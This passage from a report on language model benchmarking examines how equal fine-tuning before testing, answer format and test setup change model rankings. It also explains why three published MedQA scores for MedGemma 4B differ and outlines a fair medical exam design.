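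The researchers next gave every model the same practice, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models gained far more than the newer ones, which shrank the difference between the two groups to half a point on each test. The practice also created a gap between identical older models, with those that received it scoring 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K.

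Leaked questions probably don't explain the newer models' advantage, because it depended on the test's format. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the usual procedure measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, without listing the options. Scored that way, older and newer models were about equal. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the same answers as lettered options, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models' advantage was mostly skill at multiple choice.

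This weakens the case for recency, since a newer model can lead at equal computation without having any newer information. It also casts doubt on some differences between developers. Qwen1.5 looked better than Llama 2 and Pythia, an older open family, but after equal practice all three followed nearly the same trend. Equal practice also shrank the apparent progress since November 2023 at a given level of computation to about a sixth of its size, so practice may explain part of the fast improvement that the Densing Law describes.

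Scale, however, became a better predictor. Among the older models, the R² of MMLU accuracy against the logarithm of computation rose from 0.63 to 0.95 after they were trained on 64,000 practice examples. Unequal preparation evidently causes some of the scatter that makes scale look like a poor predictor.

The case for domain data holds up better, because a few medical studies had already fine-tuned their models equally. BioMedLM's lead over GPT-Neo and the small gains in Jeong and colleagues' comparisons both appeared after such fine-tuning. But equal fine-tuning doesn't always remove the differences between developers' models, since Mistral 7B stayed well ahead of LLaMA 2 7B.

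Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 tests, including MedMCQA and a second medical set, HeadQA. They fine-tuned each model on each test's own training questions, then compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two tests rank all the models identically and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. Fine-tuning raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. It raised τ for the two medical tests from 0.62 to 0.80, which means the share of model pairs that both tests put in the same order went from about 81% to 90%. When a smaller model wins on one medical exam and loses on another, as Qwen 3.5 9B did against Mistral Large 3, it is therefore reasonable to suspect uneven preparation.

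The result of equal practice can depend on the practice material. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small mathematics model on four sets of 1,000 examples, and its test score varied by more than 16 points depending on the set. Their alternative starts with a single example and its answer. The model then practises on the test questions without the answer key, and training rewards it for agreeing with its own most common answer.

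On a set of real hospital cases, this procedure raised MedGemma 4B's accuracy from 69.4% to 86%. It supplied only one correct diagnosis, so nearly all of the 17-point gain must have come from better use of knowledge already in the model. But practice doesn't explain every advantage. In mathematics, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions kept its lead over the base model, while most other fine-tuned versions lost theirs.

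Developers can also choose pretraining text to suit a test, which makes it harder to distinguish coverage from practice. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trains on the closest ones. Even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the questions, so this is not a leak. But if a developer did the same with MedQA, the corpus would contain more medicine because of the test, and a high score would overstate the model's knowledge of the rest of the field.

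### Three scores for MedGemma 4B

Published results for a single model can differ by more than any of these effects. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives Google's own MedQA score for the original MedGemma 4B. Buskila and Nananukul and Kejriwal tested what should be the same model on the same four-option questions:

| Who ran the model, and how | MedQA score (%) |
|---|---|
| Buskila, with a compressed copy on a local computer | 53.3 |
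| Google, the developer | 64.4 |
| Nananukul and Kejriwal, through the online service dr7.ai | 85.6 |

Sampling error is less than three points either way for each score. A leak can't explain the spread either, since the same weights would contain the same leaked questions. Several other causes are possible:

- Buskila used a copy that a member of the public had compressed to 4 bits per weight. Buskila warns that this can change accuracy by a few points.
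- Buskila's prompt asked for just the letter of the answer in a fixed format. Through dr7.ai, the model used about 1,800 tokens per question, which left room for reasoning. In Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula's tests, however, extra reasoning raised MedGemma 4B's score by only about three points.
- The service may have been running a newer version. Google reports 69.1% for MedGemma 1.5 4B, so this would account for about 5 of the 21 points between the second and third scores.
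- An online service can add its own instructions, search for documents, combine several attempts or run a different model under the same name. Nananukul and Kejriwal state that dr7.ai serves the released weights, and there is no public evidence that it did any of these things, but its customers can't inspect what it runs.

The 85.6% is the hardest of the three to believe. It is 21 points above the developer's figure and about the same as the 85.3% that Google reports for MedGemma 27B, a model almost seven times as large. The service's score for the 27B model was also high, at 92.0%, whereas *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) gives 87.7% even when the model uses extra computation to answer. Buskila's low score is easier to explain by compression and the demand for an immediate answer, although no one has tested whether those two changes together lower the score by 11 points.

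The 32-point spread is nearly five times the 6.8-point gain that Buskila measured from medical training. It is also more than twice the 14.4-point gain from a tenfold increase in model size on MIRAGE, and ten times Qwen 3.5 9B's lead over Mistral Large 3.

The apparent effect of size also depends on the source of the scores. Going from MedGemma 4B to 27B adds 20.9 points in Google's figures and 6.4 in Nananukul and Kejriwal's. If Google's scores replaced theirs in the table of eight, all three inversions involving MedGemma would disappear. That substitution mixes test procedures, so it can't establish the true ranking, but it is a good reason not to base any conclusion on those three pairs.

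Differences measured within one study, such as the 6.8 points between the two 4-bit models that Buskila tested, are more reliable than the scores themselves. Google's table also compares models under one developer's procedure. In it, Alibaba's general model Qwen3 VL 4B scored 76.8%, ahead of both 4B versions of MedGemma, even though MedGemma was trained on medical data.

### What a fair test would have to fix

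A fair test of size against data would require training models for the purpose. The simplest design has four models: a small and a large one trained on a general corpus, and another small and large pair trained on a corpus of equal length with much more medical text. Comparing the four would show the effects of parameter count and coverage, and whether medical text helps the larger model more. Testing recency would require another pair of corpora with the same amount of medical text but different end dates. Researchers would have to repeat each training run, because two runs of the same recipe can score differently.

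All the models would then need the same practice at answering exam questions, using material from a different exam. *Leaderboard Incentives* offers a theoretical argument for making this a general rule. It treats a benchmark as a game between developers and proves that current benchmarks have no stable outcome, meaning that some developer can always gain by changing its strategy. Under mild conditions, tuning every model before the test creates a single stable outcome in which the ranking follows the models' underlying quality. A hospital that plans to use a model as downloaded would still want the model's score without the extra practice.

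The exam should have unpublished questions and an answer key checked by several physicians. Each question should be answerable without its options, so that researchers can score the same models with and without them. Average scores of around 80% would leave room for stronger models to score higher. At that average, detecting a two-point difference between models four times out of five takes about 6,300 questions, or fewer if the analysis compares the models question by question. With MedQA's 1,273 questions, the difference would have to be about 4.4 points to be detected as often.

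The models would also have to run at the same numerical precision, on computers the researchers control, with the same prompt. Each would need enough tokens to finish its reasoning, which Bi and colleagues' 2,048-token limit may not have allowed. The results should list refusals separately from wrong answers, because counting them together reversed the order of the two MedGemma models on questions about changed guidelines.
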